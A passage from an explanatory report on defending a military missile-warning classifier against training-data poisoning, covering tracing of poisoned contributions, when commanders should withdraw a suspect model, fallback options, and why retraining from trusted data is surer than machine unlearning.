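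Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, try to identify the contributor responsible for an attack rather than the individual records. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. The method could be useful if the ally refused to hand over its records and trained on them at home. According to Gao and colleagues, however, tracing methods for federated learning typically need information saved during training. A programme that wants to trace errors later should therefore keep the exact dataset, code and checkpoints for every model it fields.

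### Withdrawing a suspect model

Once investigators suspect that a model in use was trained on poisoned data, commanders have to decide whether to withdraw it. If they withdraw a missile-warning model, operators could miss a launch, just as they could if they kept using a poisoned one.

A simple comparison makes the choice clearer. Suppose a clean model misses 1% of launches, operators working without it miss 5%, and a poisoned model misses every launch of the missile that an enemy is about to use. If p is the probability that the model is poisoned, keeping it leads to fewer misses on that missile only while

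p × 100% + (1 − p) × 1% < 5%,

which means p has to be below about 4%. With a worse fallback, commanders would have to tolerate more suspicion. If operators alone missed 30%, the threshold would rise to about 29%. These figures are invented, and the comparison leaves out false alarms and delays, but it shows that the decision depends heavily on the quality of the fallback.

The service has several options short of switching the model off. If the model filters events, the service can first stop the filtering, so that operators see every track, including those the model labels "not a launch". Operators can still use its "launch" alerts if they confirm each one with another sensor, in case the attacker meant to cause a false alarm. The service could also return to an older model trained before the tampering, though that model's training data may not include the new missile.

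Showing operators every track would give them about 214 a day to review, according to the Space Force's published figures, instead of the roughly 43 left after the software removes 80% of the false ones. Operators handled that many before the software existed, but a service that has since cut staff may no longer be able to. It should rehearse working without the model and measure how many events operators miss during the rehearsals.

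The Department of Defense requires test organisations to support returning a system to an earlier version or safer mode when it performs badly. That trigger is too narrow to catch a targeted attack, which may cause no visible decline in performance until the enemy launches. The programme manager must also set criteria for retesting a fielded system, and these could include evidence of tampering with any dataset used to train it.

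A failed check should not automatically take a fielded model out of service. The failure may concern only a newer dataset that the fielded model never used. An enemy who knew that any failed check would switch off the model could alter one record just before an attack to disable it. Named commanders should decide whether to withdraw the model, and they should have the authority to act within minutes and a fallback that is already running or ready to start.

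### Why retraining is surer than removing the poison

Engineers can train a replacement model from trusted data or try to remove the bad records' influence from the existing model, which researchers call machine unlearning. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), unlearning should ideally produce a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, and researchers developed approximate methods because retraining takes a lot of computing time.

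Those approximations do not reliably remove the effects of poisoned records. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on an image classifier whose owners already knew which records were poisoned, and found that its effectiveness varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. Attackers can also design training records that force a complete retraining when someone tries to unlearn them, as Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021) showed in *Hard to Forget*, so unlearning is no faster than retraining. A missile-warning classifier is small enough to retrain quickly anyway.

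Retraining can leave much of the damage in place, however, when investigators have found only some of the poisoned records. In such cases, Schoepf and Foster (2024) report in *Potion*, retraining without the identified records repaired just 40.68% of the damage because the undiscovered ones reintroduced the same trigger. Their own unlearning method repaired 93.72%.

This result is a reason not to retrain on a suspect dataset after deleting only the known bad records. The missile-warning programme should instead go back to version 3.2, or leave out everything that came from the compromised source, including records that look normal. It should also start training from new random parameters, since the suspect model's parameters may carry the poison. If no trusted version exists, as with launches recorded decades before anyone signed the archive, unlearning may also be worth trying.

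Before release, testers should run the new model on the independent test set and on every event the suspect model classified while in service. Analysts can then start with the events that only the new model classifies as launches, since some may be real launches that nobody noticed at the time.
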